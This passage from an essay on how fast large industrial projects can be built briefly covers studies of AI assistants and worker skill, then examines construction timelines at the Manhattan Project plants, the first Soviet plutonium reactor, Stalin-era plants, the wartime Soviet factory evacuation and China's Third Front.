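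That is a compression ratio of about three. The agents also seem to have learned something, because they still did better than before when the assistant was temporarily unavailable. But support agents get answers from customers within minutes, handle many similar problems each day, and become proficient within months even without it. The assistant also needed a large record of how skilled people had handled the same problems, and few shipyards or chemical plants have such a record.

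Other experiments suggest that people can finish a task with AI without learning how to do it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task using a software library they did not know. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without it. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. People who asked it for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code, which suggests that a company could improve learning by changing how trainees use it.

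Experienced staff may also lose skills when they use AI. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced it for other patients. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28 per cent of these colonoscopies before the change and 22 per cent after it. The doctors were not randomly assigned, so something else could have caused part of the fall. If the effect is real, a plant that uses AI for routine faults will need to give its senior staff regular practice without it.

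All of these studies used systems much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and none followed people for the five or more years it takes to train a shipbuilder or a process engineer. A better assistant could relieve the shortage of teachers by answering trainees' questions at any hour without taking a senior engineer away from production. It could also draw on records of faults from every plant, which are more than any person could remember.

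AI could save the most time by taking over part of the job, much as TWI split up lens grinding. If an AI system handled the design calculations and recognized common faults, a company would need fewer senior engineers for each plant and could expand until those engineers were fully occupied with the remaining problems. How far it could expand would depend on how many of the problems the system can solve. For a process that nobody has run before, the engineers and the AI would still have to wait for the plant's first results.

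## Oak Ridge and Hanford, 1942 to 1945

Between 1942 and 1945 the Manhattan Project, a secret US Army programme, built enormous plants to make the material for the first atomic bombs, using processes that nobody had tried outside a laboratory. Its managers feared that Germany was ahead of them, and by mid-1944 they were spending $100 million a month. Few projects have come closer to having unlimited money and authority, so the delays that remained are good evidence of what is hard to speed up.

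### Five plants for two materials

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction that a bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. The two are chemically identical and differ in weight by about 1 per cent, so a plant has to enrich uranium, or raise its share of uranium-235, a little at a time. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a reactor has to make it from uranium-238. A chemical plant then extracts it by remote control from intensely radioactive metal. Enriched uranium and plutonium therefore needed separate plants with almost no equipment in common.

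Four of the plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The fifth, B Reactor, was the first of three large reactors at Hanford, Washington. Most dates in the table come from *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a short history for the US Department of Energy. "Useful output" means material that another plant or the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, could use.

| Plant | Purpose | Decision | Groundbreaking | First operation | First useful output | Months from decision to useful output |
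|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-10 | small trial reactor | December 1942 | February 1943 | November 1943 | spring 1944 | about 16 |
| Y-12 | enriching uranium with magnets | December 1942 | February 1943 | autumn 1943 | February 1944 | 14 |
| B Reactor | making plutonium | December 1942 | August 1943 | September 1944 | February 1945 | 25 |
| K-25 | enriching uranium by passing a gas through barriers | December 1942 | September 1943 | early 1945 | March 1945 | 26 |
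| S-50 | enriching uranium slightly in heated columns | June 1944 | July 1944 | autumn 1944 | winter 1944–45 | about 6 |

This report dates the decision on the first four plants to President Roosevelt's approval on 28 December 1942, although committees had chosen the methods a few weeks earlier. The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* dates the start of S-50 to late autumn 1944, while Gosling's chronology dates it to March 1945. Both are probably right, since the first columns were running months before the contractor finished the rest.

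Nobody had built such plants in peacetime, so there is no ordinary time from which to calculate a compression ratio. The forecasts give some idea of what informed people thought possible. In May 1941 an American scientific committee expected no bomb before 1945. Two months later a British committee estimated two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research, told Roosevelt in March 1942 that a bomb was possible in 1944, and in December he revised this to the first half of 1945. The first test came on 16 July 1945. The American committee, which Bush had found disappointingly cautious, was the most accurate, though it did not know how much money the project would get.

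### Pursuing several methods at once

In May 1942 the scientists in charge were considering four methods, one for making plutonium and three for enriching uranium. They could not tell which was best, so they recommended developing all four as fast as possible. In November they dropped the centrifuge because the trial machines kept breaking.

If the government had chosen only one method of enriching uranium, it would probably have chosen the wrong one. A review in late 1942, led by the chemical engineer Warren Lewis, gave K-25's method first priority and recommended building only a small version of Y-12. K-25 produced nothing until March 1945, so following that advice would almost certainly have left the government without a uranium bomb that summer.

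If each of three methods has an even chance of working by the deadline, and their problems are unrelated, a government that backs one has a 50 per cent chance of success. Backing all three raises the chance that at least one works to 87.5 per cent, for about three times the money.

By 1944 none of the three uranium plants at Oak Ridge looked likely to make enough material alone. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, therefore had them work in sequence, with S-50 and K-25 supplying slightly enriched uranium for Y-12 to enrich further. The National Park Service says the plants were designed to operate together. Gosling, in a more detailed account, describes the arrangement as a later fix that required extensive changes to Y-12's equipment.

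Much of the money went to plants that ran only briefly. S-50 closed on 9 September 1945, less than a year after it started, and Y-12 began shutting down the same month. K-25, which used the method the British had given up on in 1944, turned out to be the better long-term investment.

### Building before the designs were ready

Groves took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942, after overseeing construction of the Pentagon. His predecessor had delayed buying the Tennessee site to study it further, but Groves moved to buy it within two days. About 3,000 residents left within weeks. At Hanford, many landowners went to court over the Army's offers, and the officer in charge settled with them because he valued time more than money.

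In October 1942 Groves gave the reactor scientists in Chicago a week to choose a design, telling them that even a wrong decision was better than none. They chose a reactor cooled by helium. The following February DuPont, which was to build it, concluded that the machinery might not be ready in time and switched to water cooling. The first choice had been wrong, but reversing it did little harm because nobody had poured any concrete. By then the engineers had learned a lot about both designs.

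On 1 December 1942, Groves told DuPont to begin design and construction. The first chain reaction took place the next day in a racket court at the University of Chicago.

At Y-12, Groves gave the engineers six weeks from 5 January 1943 to freeze the design of the first machines, but they took ten, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)*. By then builders had been working on the first production building for a month, and they were soon using blueprints faster than the designers could draw them. At Hanford, crews broke ground for B Reactor's cooling works on 27 August 1943, more than five weeks before DuPont released the drawings of the reactor itself, according to the Department of Energy.

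K-25 was the biggest gamble. Its builders started on a U-shaped building half a mile long in September 1943, before anyone could make the barrier, a metal membrane with millions of tiny holes that the process depended on. A company would normally have waited for a working sample before starting construction.

Designing the plutonium plant alongside the research wasted a great deal of work. Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945 account, that it caused confusion and inefficiency. Scientists had to investigate every possible cause of failure, however unlikely, and Smyth expected that a large share of their results would never serve their intended purpose.

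### Skipping pilot plants and keeping one

Chemical companies normally test a new process in a small pilot plant before they build a large one. In November 1942 the Army's policy committee for the project decided to skip this stage. Y-12 and K-25 went straight from laboratory equipment to full size. DuPont insisted on keeping a pilot plant for plutonium, and it became X-10.

X-10 was a poor model for cooling the Hanford reactors because it used air rather than water. It also started up in November 1943, more than two months after groundbreaking for B Reactor, so it could not influence the early construction. But the operators of its small chemical plant found that one planned step in extracting plutonium did not work well, and Hanford changed that step before its own plant was complete.

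X-10 saved the most time at Los Alamos. Scientists there had worked with tiny samples of plutonium made in laboratory machines until larger samples from X-10 began arriving in spring 1944. The X-10 samples contained an impurity that ruled out the bomb design they had planned to use for plutonium. They abandoned that design on 17 July and put most of their effort into a more difficult one, which was ready a year later. Without X-10, they would have had to wait for Hanford's first plutonium in February 1945 to discover the problem, and the plutonium bomb could easily have come six months later.

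S-50 was the quickest plant for similar reasons. The Navy had been developing the process independently since 1941 and was finishing a 100-column plant in Philadelphia when Groves learned of it. He ordered a version with 2,142 columns. The contractor repeated one design many times and used steam from K-25's power station, which was almost ready and had little other demand for its steam. Groves gave the contractor 90 days. The complete plant took about nine months from his order, but parts of it were producing well before then.

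### Silver and priority ratings

Y-12's magnets needed huge coils of wire, but copper was scarce because ammunition makers used so much of it. The Army instead borrowed silver, which conducts electricity slightly better than copper, from the Treasury. Berkeley Lab, where the physicist Ernest Lawrence had developed the process Y-12 used, puts the amount at 14,700 tons. The Treasury eventually got nearly all of the silver back.

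The silver replaced about 13,000 tons of copper, a little over 1 per cent of what American mines produced in 1943. The government could have taken that much from other users, but the loan let Groves avoid a dispute over it. Lending the silver took almost nothing away from the war effort, because it was sitting in vaults.

Gosling notes that Groves also secured a higher priority rating within two days of his appointment. Until then the project was rated AA-3, which put it behind many military orders. On 19 September 1942 the head of the War Production Board signed a letter that let Groves use AAA, the highest rating, when a lower one was not enough. Officials meant AAA for emergencies, so the project normally used lower ratings and turned to AAA when an order was held up.

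A high priority rating put the project's orders ahead of others, but the project still could not get equipment that manufacturers had not yet learned to make. Y-12 still ran short of electronic tubes, generators and regulators. According to the Department of Energy, some of K-25's suppliers had to build new factories before they could start on their orders.

At Hanford in the summer of 1943, DuPont also had too few workers and too few final drawings to build everything at once. It stopped work on the plants that would extract the plutonium and moved the crews to B Reactor. By the end of the year, only two large holes had been dug for the extraction plants. The first plant was finished in December 1944, just as the reactor's first batch of fuel was ready to come out. DuPont had used nearly all the time it could delay the plant without holding up plutonium production.

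### The operators at Y-12

Y-12 separated uranium in vacuum tanks called calutrons, set between magnets in large loops known as racetracks. The plant eventually had 1,152 calutrons, according to the Nuclear Museum. In California, only scientists had run the machines, but there were far too few scientists to run Y-12, which employed 22,000 people at its peak, according to the National Park Service (2023).

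Tennessee Eastman, the chemical company that operated the plant, hired mostly young women, many straight from local high schools. Each watched two control panels and adjusted the dials to keep the needles in the right range. They didn't know what the plant was making. The company hired and trained nearly 5,000 operating and maintenance staff while the builders were still at work. A test unit built in summer 1943 was used both to test the magnets and to train operators (Department of Energy, 2013).

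Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, later recalled a contest in which the operators produced more than a team of Lawrence's scientists. He said the scientists kept investigating why a needle had moved, while the operators just moved it back. This is only an anecdote, but it fits what other wartime employers found when they split skilled work into narrow jobs.

As at other war plants, workers in narrow jobs depended on a smaller number of people with broader skills. About 200 of Lawrence's staff had moved to Oak Ridge by 1944. Operators could not repair a failed racetrack, and in early 1944 the maintenance crews could not keep up with the breakdowns, so training more operators would not have helped.

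### The delays that remained

Y-12 was the first plant to run into trouble. In January 1943 Groves demanded a working racetrack by 1 July. Crews framed the building for the test magnets in three weeks, but the magnets were not ready for testing until late summer. The first production racetrack started that autumn and failed. Tanks leaked and moved out of line, welds broke, and dirt in the cooling oil caused short circuits in the magnet coils. On 15 December Groves shut it down and sent the coils back to their manufacturer for cleaning.

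The second racetrack started in mid-January 1944 and was not much more reliable. By the end of February it had made about 200 grams of material with only 12 per cent uranium-235. The first four racetracks did not run together until April, four months late. A pilot plant would have revealed some of these faults earlier, but building and running one would have taken months. Skipping the pilot plant probably saved time at Y-12, though less than originally planned.

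Problems making the barrier delayed K-25. The material had to resist a very corrosive gas, and samples that worked in the laboratory were hard to reproduce in a factory. In late summer 1943 Groves reduced the plant's role and cancelled the most difficult part of it. By early 1944 manufacturers still could not make good enough barrier, so Groves ordered a crash programme to produce so much that the small usable share would be sufficient. Much of the building was standing by then, so more builders would not have made the plant start producing sooner. The plant eventually cost about $500 million, five times the estimate Roosevelt had approved.

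A fuel shortage almost delayed B Reactor. Each piece of uranium had to be sealed in an aluminium can before the reactor could run. The cans were a tiny part of the project's cost, but many failed their tests because of bad welds. In the summer of 1944, with the reactor nearly complete, there were still too few good pieces to fill it.

On 27 September 1944 B Reactor ran for about three hours at a higher power than any reactor before it. Then the power began to fall, and by the following evening the reactor had stopped. It stopped because the chain reaction produced xenon, which absorbs the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The problem had not appeared in X-10 because that reactor ran at much lower power.

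DuPont's engineers had given the reactor about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, which some scientists had complained was excessive caution. Fuel in the extra channels let the reactor overcome the effect of the xenon, and the first batch of irradiated fuel came out on 25 December. Without them, DuPont would have had to enlarge a radioactive reactor or build a new one, and its second reactor, already half built, would have had the same fault. The extra channels took time to build, but they probably saved far more. Overlapping research and construction is much safer when the design includes spare capacity for unexpected problems.

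The fuel then had to stay in storage for several weeks while its radioactivity fell, a wait that more workers could not have shortened. After extraction and purification, the first plutonium reached Los Alamos on 2 February 1945, 39 days after the fuel had left the reactor.

### Waiting for enough material

The plants had to accumulate enough material for a bomb, and their output was lowest at the beginning. Suppose a customer needs 800 units from a plant whose output climbs steadily from zero to 100 units a month over ten months and then stays there. The plant makes 500 units during the climb and the other 300 in the next three months, so the customer waits 13 months. Two such plants started together would cut the wait to about nine months, rather than halving it to six and a half, because the output of both would still be climbing the whole time.

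Groves doubled the planned size of Y-12 in September 1943, after Los Alamos warned that a bomb might need three times as much material as it had estimated. The expansion helped, but most of the new machines arrived during 1944 and had faults at first. By the winter of 1944–45, twelve racetracks were running more reliably. The plant had enough uranium for one bomb by late July 1945, about a year and a half after its first shipment.

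The wait for plutonium was shorter. Hanford delivered it in quantity from May 1945, enough for the test in July and a bomb in August.

### Construction, development and ramp

Roosevelt approved the bomb effort in a note to Bush on 19 January 1942, just under 42 months before the test in July 1945. The table divides that period for each of the three main plants, with Y-12's first operation dated to the beginning of November 1943.

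| Plant | Months before groundbreaking | Months from groundbreaking to first operation | Months from first operation to mid-July 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B Reactor | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| Y-12 | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| K-25 | 20 | 18 | 4 |

For K-25, first operation means the official start of production on 12 March 1945. Construction took about a third of the time at B Reactor, a fifth at Y-12 and two-fifths at K-25. Development and design took most of the months before groundbreaking. The last column includes the time spent on ramping up, accumulating material and, at Y-12, a good deal of further building.

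These construction shares overstate how long the project waited for builders. The 18 months at K-25 include the wait for the barrier. At Hanford, crews began on the cooling works in August 1943 but did not start on the reactor until February 1944, when they had the drawings. They then needed only about seven months to build it. If they had finished that summer, they would have had to wait for the fuel cans.

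The Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that ran the project, dated the construction of the whole Hanford works from March 1943 to March 1945. This took longer than the 13 months for B Reactor because it included the roads, the workers' camp, two more reactors and the remaining extraction plants. The 13 months are the better measure of how soon the first plutonium could arrive.

Faster construction could have shortened the whole programme by a few months at most. The programme would have saved much more time if its engineers had known in 1942 how to make the diffusion barrier, seal the uranium fuel in cans and keep the magnet oil clean.

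### What the project inherited

Counting from January 1942 leaves out three years of research. Two German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and by early 1942 scientists in several countries had worked out roughly how much material a bomb needed and how to get it. The British committee's report of July 1941 persuaded American officials that a bomb could be built during the war. The test came 79 months after the discovery, and the official effort accounts for only 42 of those months, a little more than half.

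Some plants had a bigger head start than others. Enrichment with magnets was a latecomer, and Lawrence pursued it seriously only from the autumn of 1941, according to the Department of Energy's *Y-12 Electromagnetic Separation Plant*. Yet Y-12, which used this method, delivered first. Lawrence already had large magnets built for research and could turn one into a trial machine within months.

The project also had ore on hand. A Belgian company had shipped rich uranium ore from the Congo to New York in 1940 because the Germans might seize it, and 1,200 tons were stored on Staten Island. The planners expected to need 150 tons by mid-1944. Even the mines that opened quickly in the post-war uranium boom took up to three years, so without the stockpile, ore supply could have determined how long the project took.

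Oak Ridge had electricity nearby from the Tennessee Valley dams, and Hanford had it from Grand Coulee and Bonneville. The project built its own power station for K-25, but it never had to wait years for a dam to be built.

Oak Ridge probably used about 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States at the end of the war, enough for a large city. Gosling repeats a claim that it used one-seventh, which must be wrong. American power stations were then producing about 30 gigawatts on average, so one-seventh would be over 4 gigawatts, several times the output of the whole Tennessee Valley system.

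The companies were as important as the dams. DuPont had recently built its powder works in Indiana, and by 1943 it expected to move staff from explosives to plutonium. It was reluctant at first, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, and it took the job for its costs plus one dollar. Chrysler, Westinghouse, General Electric and Union Carbide also had major contracts. These companies knew how to design a large plant, order ten thousand parts and have them delivered in the right sequence, although they did not know how to enrich uranium. The government would have needed many more years if it had been forced to create such companies first.

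### What other war programmes gave up

By the end of the war the Manhattan Project had spent about $2.2 billion, less than 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war. Employment peaked in mid-1944 at roughly 130,000 people, a similarly small share of American workers. Because the project was so small relative to the economy, the government could give it first claim on almost any resource without stopping other programmes. It could not have done the same for aircraft, ships and tanks, because they made up most of the demand.

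The burden was heavier in a few scarce trades. Los Alamos recruited physicists from the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Robert Bacher, who later headed a Los Alamos division. In late 1944 James Conant, Bush's deputy, hired every civilian machinist he could find for Los Alamos and brought in enlisted soldiers with technical skills. Y-12 used electronic parts that radar makers also wanted. Nobody seems to have measured how much these transfers delayed other weapons.

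Even on a programme this small, construction workers were hard to keep. Hanford was remote, and the thousands of people who arrived in its first summer found tents, barracks and nothing to do after work. Many left. Turnover fell after DuPont and the Army raised pay, added recreation halls and improved services. The camp and the town together had about 50,000 people by the summer of 1944.

### The first Soviet plutonium reactor

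The Soviet Union built its first large reactor a few years later, using more coercion than the Americans had and information that they had lacked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, had been passing secrets to Soviet agents since 1942, according to Gosling. In August 1945 the American government also published Smyth's report, which outlined the methods that had worked. Soviet engineers therefore knew that a water-cooled reactor of graphite and uranium could make enough plutonium for a bomb.

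Lavrenty Beria, a former head of the political police, ran the programme. He chose a site in a forest near Kyshtym in the Urals, where tens of thousands of prisoners and construction troops did much of the building.

| Event | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction | December 1942 | December 1946 |
| Work begins on the first large reactor | August 1943 | 1946 |
| That reactor starts | September 1944 | June 1948 |
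| First plutonium for a bomb | February 1945 | early 1949 |
| Bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 |

The United States took about 31 months to get from its first chain reaction to its first bomb test, and the Soviet Union took about 32. The Soviet production reactor started 18 months after the country's first chain reaction, compared with 22 months for B Reactor in the United States, but only because its construction had begun before the small experimental reactor in Moscow was running. The Soviet reactor took nearly two years to build, compared with 13 months for B Reactor, even though B Reactor was designed for more than twice the power.

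The design information must have saved the Soviet engineers some time, because they did not have to develop several kinds of reactor before choosing one. But they lost time obtaining things the Americans already had. The Soviet Union had very little uranium, and it relied heavily on material seized in Germany for its first reactors while its new mines in Saxony were still expanding. Its factories also had to learn to make very pure graphite and uranium in a country badly damaged by the war.

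Prisoners could dig foundations and pour concrete, but they could not make up for the shortage of pure materials or experienced engineers. Knowing the American design did not prevent faults in the Soviet version either. Pieces of fuel stuck in their channels, and the aluminium tubes around them corroded and leaked. In January 1949 the operators had to shut the reactor down for about two months to replace the tubes. Uranium was too scarce to throw away, so workers removed the irradiated fuel for reuse, and many received dangerous doses of radiation.

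In June 1945 an American government committee estimated, after talking to industrialists, that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in building such plants. The first Soviet atomic test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

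## Forced construction in the Soviet Union and China

Stalin's government had been using forced labour on large projects for more than fifteen years by the time prisoners worked on the first Soviet plutonium reactor. It could send people to any site, ignore the cost and imprison managers who missed a deadline. The American government of 1942 had similar urgency and more money, but it had to hire most of its workers. Comparing the two gives some idea of what coercion added.

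The table gives approximate dates for four plants. For the steelworks, first output means pig iron, the crude metal that a blast furnace makes from ore.

| Plant | Decision | Construction began | First output | Planned output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitogorsk steelworks | December 1928 | March 1929 | February 1932 | not before 1943 |
| Stalingrad tractor plant | spring 1929 | mid-1929 | June 1930 | April 1932 |
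| Panzhihua steelworks | 1964 | 1965 | July 1970 | about 1980 |
| Second Automobile Works | 1964 | April 1967 | September 1970 | second half of the 1980s |

### Magnitogorsk

Magnitogorsk stands beside a mountain of iron ore in the southern Urals. Siegelbaum writes in *Magnetic Mountain* that Soviet planners modelled the steelworks and its city on Gary, Indiana, and meant to outdo it.

Preparation took longer than the construction needed to produce the first iron. Design work began in May 1925 and large-scale construction in March 1929, according to Bunker 42's *American engineers did not believe* (2023), a chronology on a Moscow museum's website. The first iron came just under three years later. The drawings were still not final in 1929 because the government kept enlarging the project, from 656,000 tonnes of iron a year to 2.5 million. It did not hire Arthur McKee, an engineering company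 in Cleveland, Ohio, to design the larger works until March 1930. Much of the heavy equipment came from the United States and Germany.

The government wanted the first furnace running by October 1931, but crews lit it on 31 January 1932, about four months late. McKee's engineers had advised waiting for milder weather, and breakdowns interrupted the first weeks of operation. In March, Stalin congratulated the workers on the furnace's "full operation" at over a thousand tons a day (Stalin 1932, *Magnitogorsk Iron and Steel Works Project, Magnitogorsk*). The furnace reportedly reached its daily quota of 1,037 tons by 28 March, so his claim may be based on only a few days at that rate.

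One furnace was also a small part of the plan. At 1,037 tons a day each, it would take between six and seven furnaces running continuously to produce 2.5 million tonnes a year. Magnitogorsk had four when Germany invaded in 1941, and Time reported that the sixth started at Christmas 1943. According to URBC (2019), a Urals news agency, the works began making steel in 1933 and opened its first mill for rolling bars and beams in August 1934, two and a half years after the plant's official opening.

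U.S. Steel had built its Gary works with paid workers, and faster than the Soviet Union built Magnitogorsk. Construction began in 1906, and the plant made iron in December 1908 and steel a few weeks later. The comparison is not quite fair to the Soviet builders, because Gary was close to Chicago and its railways while Magnitogorsk was on empty steppe, but it gives no evidence that coercion produced steel sooner.

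Siegelbaum notes that most workers at Magnitogorsk had no industrial skills. Some were enthusiasts, including the American John Scott, who went there at the age of 20 and described himself in his memoir as one of many who would rather build blast furnaces than own a second pair of shoes. Tens of thousands of others were peasants whom the state had stripped of their farms and exiled. Many lived in tents through their first winter, and many died, especially children. The historian Stephen Kotkin documented very high turnover among the workers who were free to leave.

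Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths at the site. The government exported grain to help pay for foreign machines, and it kept exporting during the famine of the early 1930s. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimate that the famine killed 5.5 to 6.5 million people. Forced collectivization and grain seizures were the main causes, so the construction programme accounts for only part of that toll.

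### The Stalingrad tractor plant

The Soviet Union tried to copy an American tractor on its own before it bought a complete factory. A government commission chose Ford's Fordson in May 1923. Six years later, Ford's production director visited Leningrad and found the Red Putilov works still failing to mass-produce it (Melnikova-Raich, 2010).

For the Stalingrad tractor plant, the Soviet government hired the Detroit architect Albert Kahn, who had designed many of Ford's factories. American companies made the steel frame and shipped it in pieces, and American supervisors helped put it up. The main construction took about a year. The first tractor came off the line on 17 June 1930, nine days before a Communist Party congress opened in Moscow.

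The plant was designed to build 144 tractors a day, or about 50,000 a year. It first reached that rate in April 1932, 22 months after it opened in June 1930, so reaching full output took nearly twice as long as construction. Time reported that the plant ended 1930 about 47,000 tractors short of a target of 50,000, which implies that it built about 3,000. Later accounts give only about 1,000. The reported target makes little sense for a plant that opened in June, and the magazine may have confused it with the annual capacity.

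Time also reported 2,789 machine breakdowns in four months, or 23 a day. The government responded with a mock award, the "Order of the Camel", to shame workers for laziness and breakage. Most of the workers were novices.

Managers caused some of the trouble. According to a December 1930 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, the plant hired American specialists before their machines had left the United States. When the first group arrived, only 20 per cent of the machinery was there. The foundry and forge stood idle for lack of tools, and when the forge did start, 80 per cent of what it made was scrap. Workers assembled the first tractors with unhardened crankshafts, and the factory had to stop production after four.

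The Stalingrad plant had made a total of 37,000 tractors by September 1932, according to Pravda figures cited in *Soviet Motor Output* (Papers Past). That is about a third of what it would have made at full capacity since opening. Pravda, the party newspaper, complained that Stalingrad and the three other new vehicle plants alternated between "wild rushes" and near-stagnation, and that none had met its plan. Pravda is more believable here than when it reported successes, because it had little reason to exaggerate a failure.

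A second tractor plant, at Kharkov in Ukraine, had somewhat higher early output. It largely copied Stalingrad's buildings and made the same tractor, and it produced 10,100 in its first eleven months, about 900 a month. Stalingrad had averaged only about 500 a month in its first half-year, even by Time's higher figure. Long ramp-ups were still common. Commercial Motor's *New Light on the Soviet Industry* describes a farm machinery factory completed in 1931 that was not expected to reach full capacity until 1933.

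### Moving factories in 1941

After Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet government sent whole factories east by train. The usual count is 1,523 large plants. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* puts the number of people evacuated in 1941 and 1942 at 17 to 25 million.

The plants' restart dates are much less certain. Potemkina and Klimanov (2020), in *Modern Russian Historiography and Prospects for Studying the Industrial Evacuation*, trace the figure of 1,200 plants working by mid-1942 to a leading Russian historian who gave no source for it. Another historian counts over 1,300 restarted plants and says the evacuation was complete by spring 1942. A third found that the Urals tank industry began operating normally only in mid-1943. These dates can all be right, because a plant counts as restarted when a few of its machines are running.

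Wartime newspapers made moving a factory sound easier. Evening Post's *Soviet Industry* (1941), a New Zealand newspaper report, describes a Leningrad factory that resumed production "in full swing" three weeks after crews had dismantled it and loaded it onto trains. It had merged with a small local plant, which may have accounted for much of the output.

The best evidence on individual plants comes from *The Evacuation of Soviet Tank Industry Enterprises in 1941* (Ermolov 2010), which uses the tank industry's archives. Ermolov considers the first move, of a tank-engine workshop from Leningrad to Sverdlovsk in the Urals, the most successful. The government ordered it on 5 July. The last of the 16 trains left on 23 July, and all had arrived by 15 August with 1,022 machines and 3,260 employees. Even so, the workshop made only 204 of a planned 500 engines by the end of the year.

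The move of the Kharkov plant that made the T-34 tank was more typical. In September the government planned to send half of the plant to Nizhny Tagil in the Urals, get it working there and only then move the rest, so that production would never stop. The Germans advanced too fast for this, and on 4 October the government ordered everything out by 15 October. Officials certified that all the important equipment had left, but the losses became clear only later.

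The plant's biggest loss was its workforce. It had employed about 18,000 production workers in 1940, and fewer than 2,900 of them reached Nizhny Tagil, along with about two-fifths of the engineers and technicians. The government had promised housing for 40,000 people by January 1942, but by the end of February builders had finished enough for only 20,000, mostly in dugouts. Many of the dugouts flooded in the spring, and some workers fled.

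Nizhny Tagil began delivering tanks in December 1941. By the figures historians usually quote, it made about 225 in March 1942, roughly Kharkov's monthly output before the move. The plant therefore took about five months to regain its old output, and the total shortfall over those months was about three months' production.

Ford needed 20 months to get from a decision to its first bomber at Willow Run. The Soviet plant took five months, but it had far less to create. Its engineers had finished the design and corrected many of its faults, and the machine tools, dies and fixtures already existed. The plant at Nizhny Tagil had made railway wagons and had its own steel furnaces and large empty halls. A new tank factory would have had to order machine tools, for which buyers in the United States were then waiting most of a year.

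A moved plant took longer to resume production when it also had to change its product. Leningrad's Plant 174 received orders in September 1941 to move to another city and make a light tank there. In March 1942, before the plant had fully unpacked, the government sent it on to Omsk in Siberia to make the T-34 instead. The merged plant in Omsk started production in June and made 110 tanks in December, against a plan of 250.

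Harrison (1992), in *Barbarossa*, reports that Soviet aircraft output fell from more than 2,200 a month in the third quarter of 1941 to barely 1,000 in the fourth. Monthly output of medium and heavy tanks fell from 540 to 400. Production fell both because plants were being moved and because the country had lost many of its mines and steelworks. The interior lacked spare housing, electricity and railway capacity for the new arrivals. Harrison (1994), in *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*, treats the relocation as complete only after the winter of 1942–43.

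Better preparation would have helped the evacuation. Harrison says leaders improvised it without advance planning, because before the war it was treasonous to suggest that an invader might get so far. But *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, notes that since the 1920s military planners had been listing factories to move and interior sites to receive them. Those plans covered factories near the border, within bomber range, and would have been of limited use once Germany was taking most of Ukraine.

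### China's Third Front

In 1964 Mao Zedong ordered a second industrial base in the mountains of inland China because he feared war with the United States and, increasingly, with the Soviet Union. Planners called the base the Third Front. About 15 million people helped build it. Most were not prisoners, but the state assigned them to projects, and refusing was difficult.

The steelworks at Panzhihua, in the far south of Sichuan province, was one of the largest projects. It produced its first iron six years after the decision to build it. Those six years include no time for exploration, because surveyors had found the ore during the Second World War. The ore contains so much titanium that it clogged ordinary blast furnaces, and engineers spent about two of the six years on trials at other steelworks before they could smelt it reliably. The site had no railway until 1970, and more than 2,000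 people died building the Chengdu–Kunming line that serves it.

Politics delayed the work further. The Cultural Revolution derailed the Third Front in late 1966, according to *Proletarian China*, a history of Chinese labour. The leadership ordered a second wave of construction in 1969, after clashes on the Soviet border, but lost much of its interest in 1972 as relations with the United States improved. Panzhihua made its first steel in 1971 and its first rolled steel in 1974, and reached its planned output of 1.5 million tonnes of steel in about 1980.

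Two other Third Front steelworks took even longer to become useful. The Jiuquan works made 620,000 tonnes of pig iron in 1985 but only 5,900 tonnes of steel, according to the notes to *The Third Front* (Naughton 1988). The Shuicheng works made 500,000 tonnes of iron and 35,000 tonnes of steel.

The Second Automobile Works shows the effect of the site more clearly, because it can be compared with China's first. The Soviet Union designed and equipped the first plant, in the northeastern city of Changchun, which broke ground in 1953 and produced its first trucks in 1956. Chinese engineers had to provide most of the designs and machines for the second. Planners spread it through mountain valleys around Shiyan, a small town in Hubei province, to protect it from bombing. They did not settle on the site until 1966, and political fighting delayed most of the construction until 1969.

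The second works made its first trucks just in time for the National Day parade on 1 October 1970. Workers had built them largely by hand, and regular production of the first model began only in 1975. Builders had made some workshop walls of rammed earth to save money and time, and later crews had to replace them.

Panzhihua produced its first iron on 1 July, the anniversary of the Communist Party's founding. A first-output date that falls on a political holiday is probably genuine, but it usually marks a demonstration rather than the start of steady production.

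Remote sites could also create permanent problems. The water at a bearing factory in Gansu province turned out to be contaminated, and lorries were still bringing in drinking water in the 1980s. Naughton judges that the Third Front did more lasting harm to China's economic development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution did. There seems to be no reliable count of deaths across the whole programme.

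### Where forced labour saved time

Forced labour works best on jobs that many unskilled people can do side by side. Between 1931 and 1933 the Soviet political police had more than 100,000 prisoners dig a canal from the White Sea to the Baltic, mostly with hand tools. They finished 227 kilometres in about 20 months, and at least 12,000 of them died. The canal was too shallow for most seagoing ships, so even on this kind of job, part of the speed came from building to a lower standard.

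Coercion also brought workers to places where few would have gone by choice, and kept some of them there. The exiled peasants at Magnitogorsk could not legally leave, whereas many paid workers at Hanford quit. Coercion removed a recruitment delay and let crews dig through the winter, but the workers suffered terribly.

Coercion did not speed up design or the delivery of equipment. Dnieprostroi and Magnitogorsk depended on imported machinery, and Soviet officials could not order American or German companies to deliver it sooner. The Stalingrad tractor plant took about 13 months from the decision to its first tractor. Chrysler, with a paid workforce in Detroit, took about 10 months to produce its first tank. Tanks were harder to make than tractors, but Chrysler had decades of experience.

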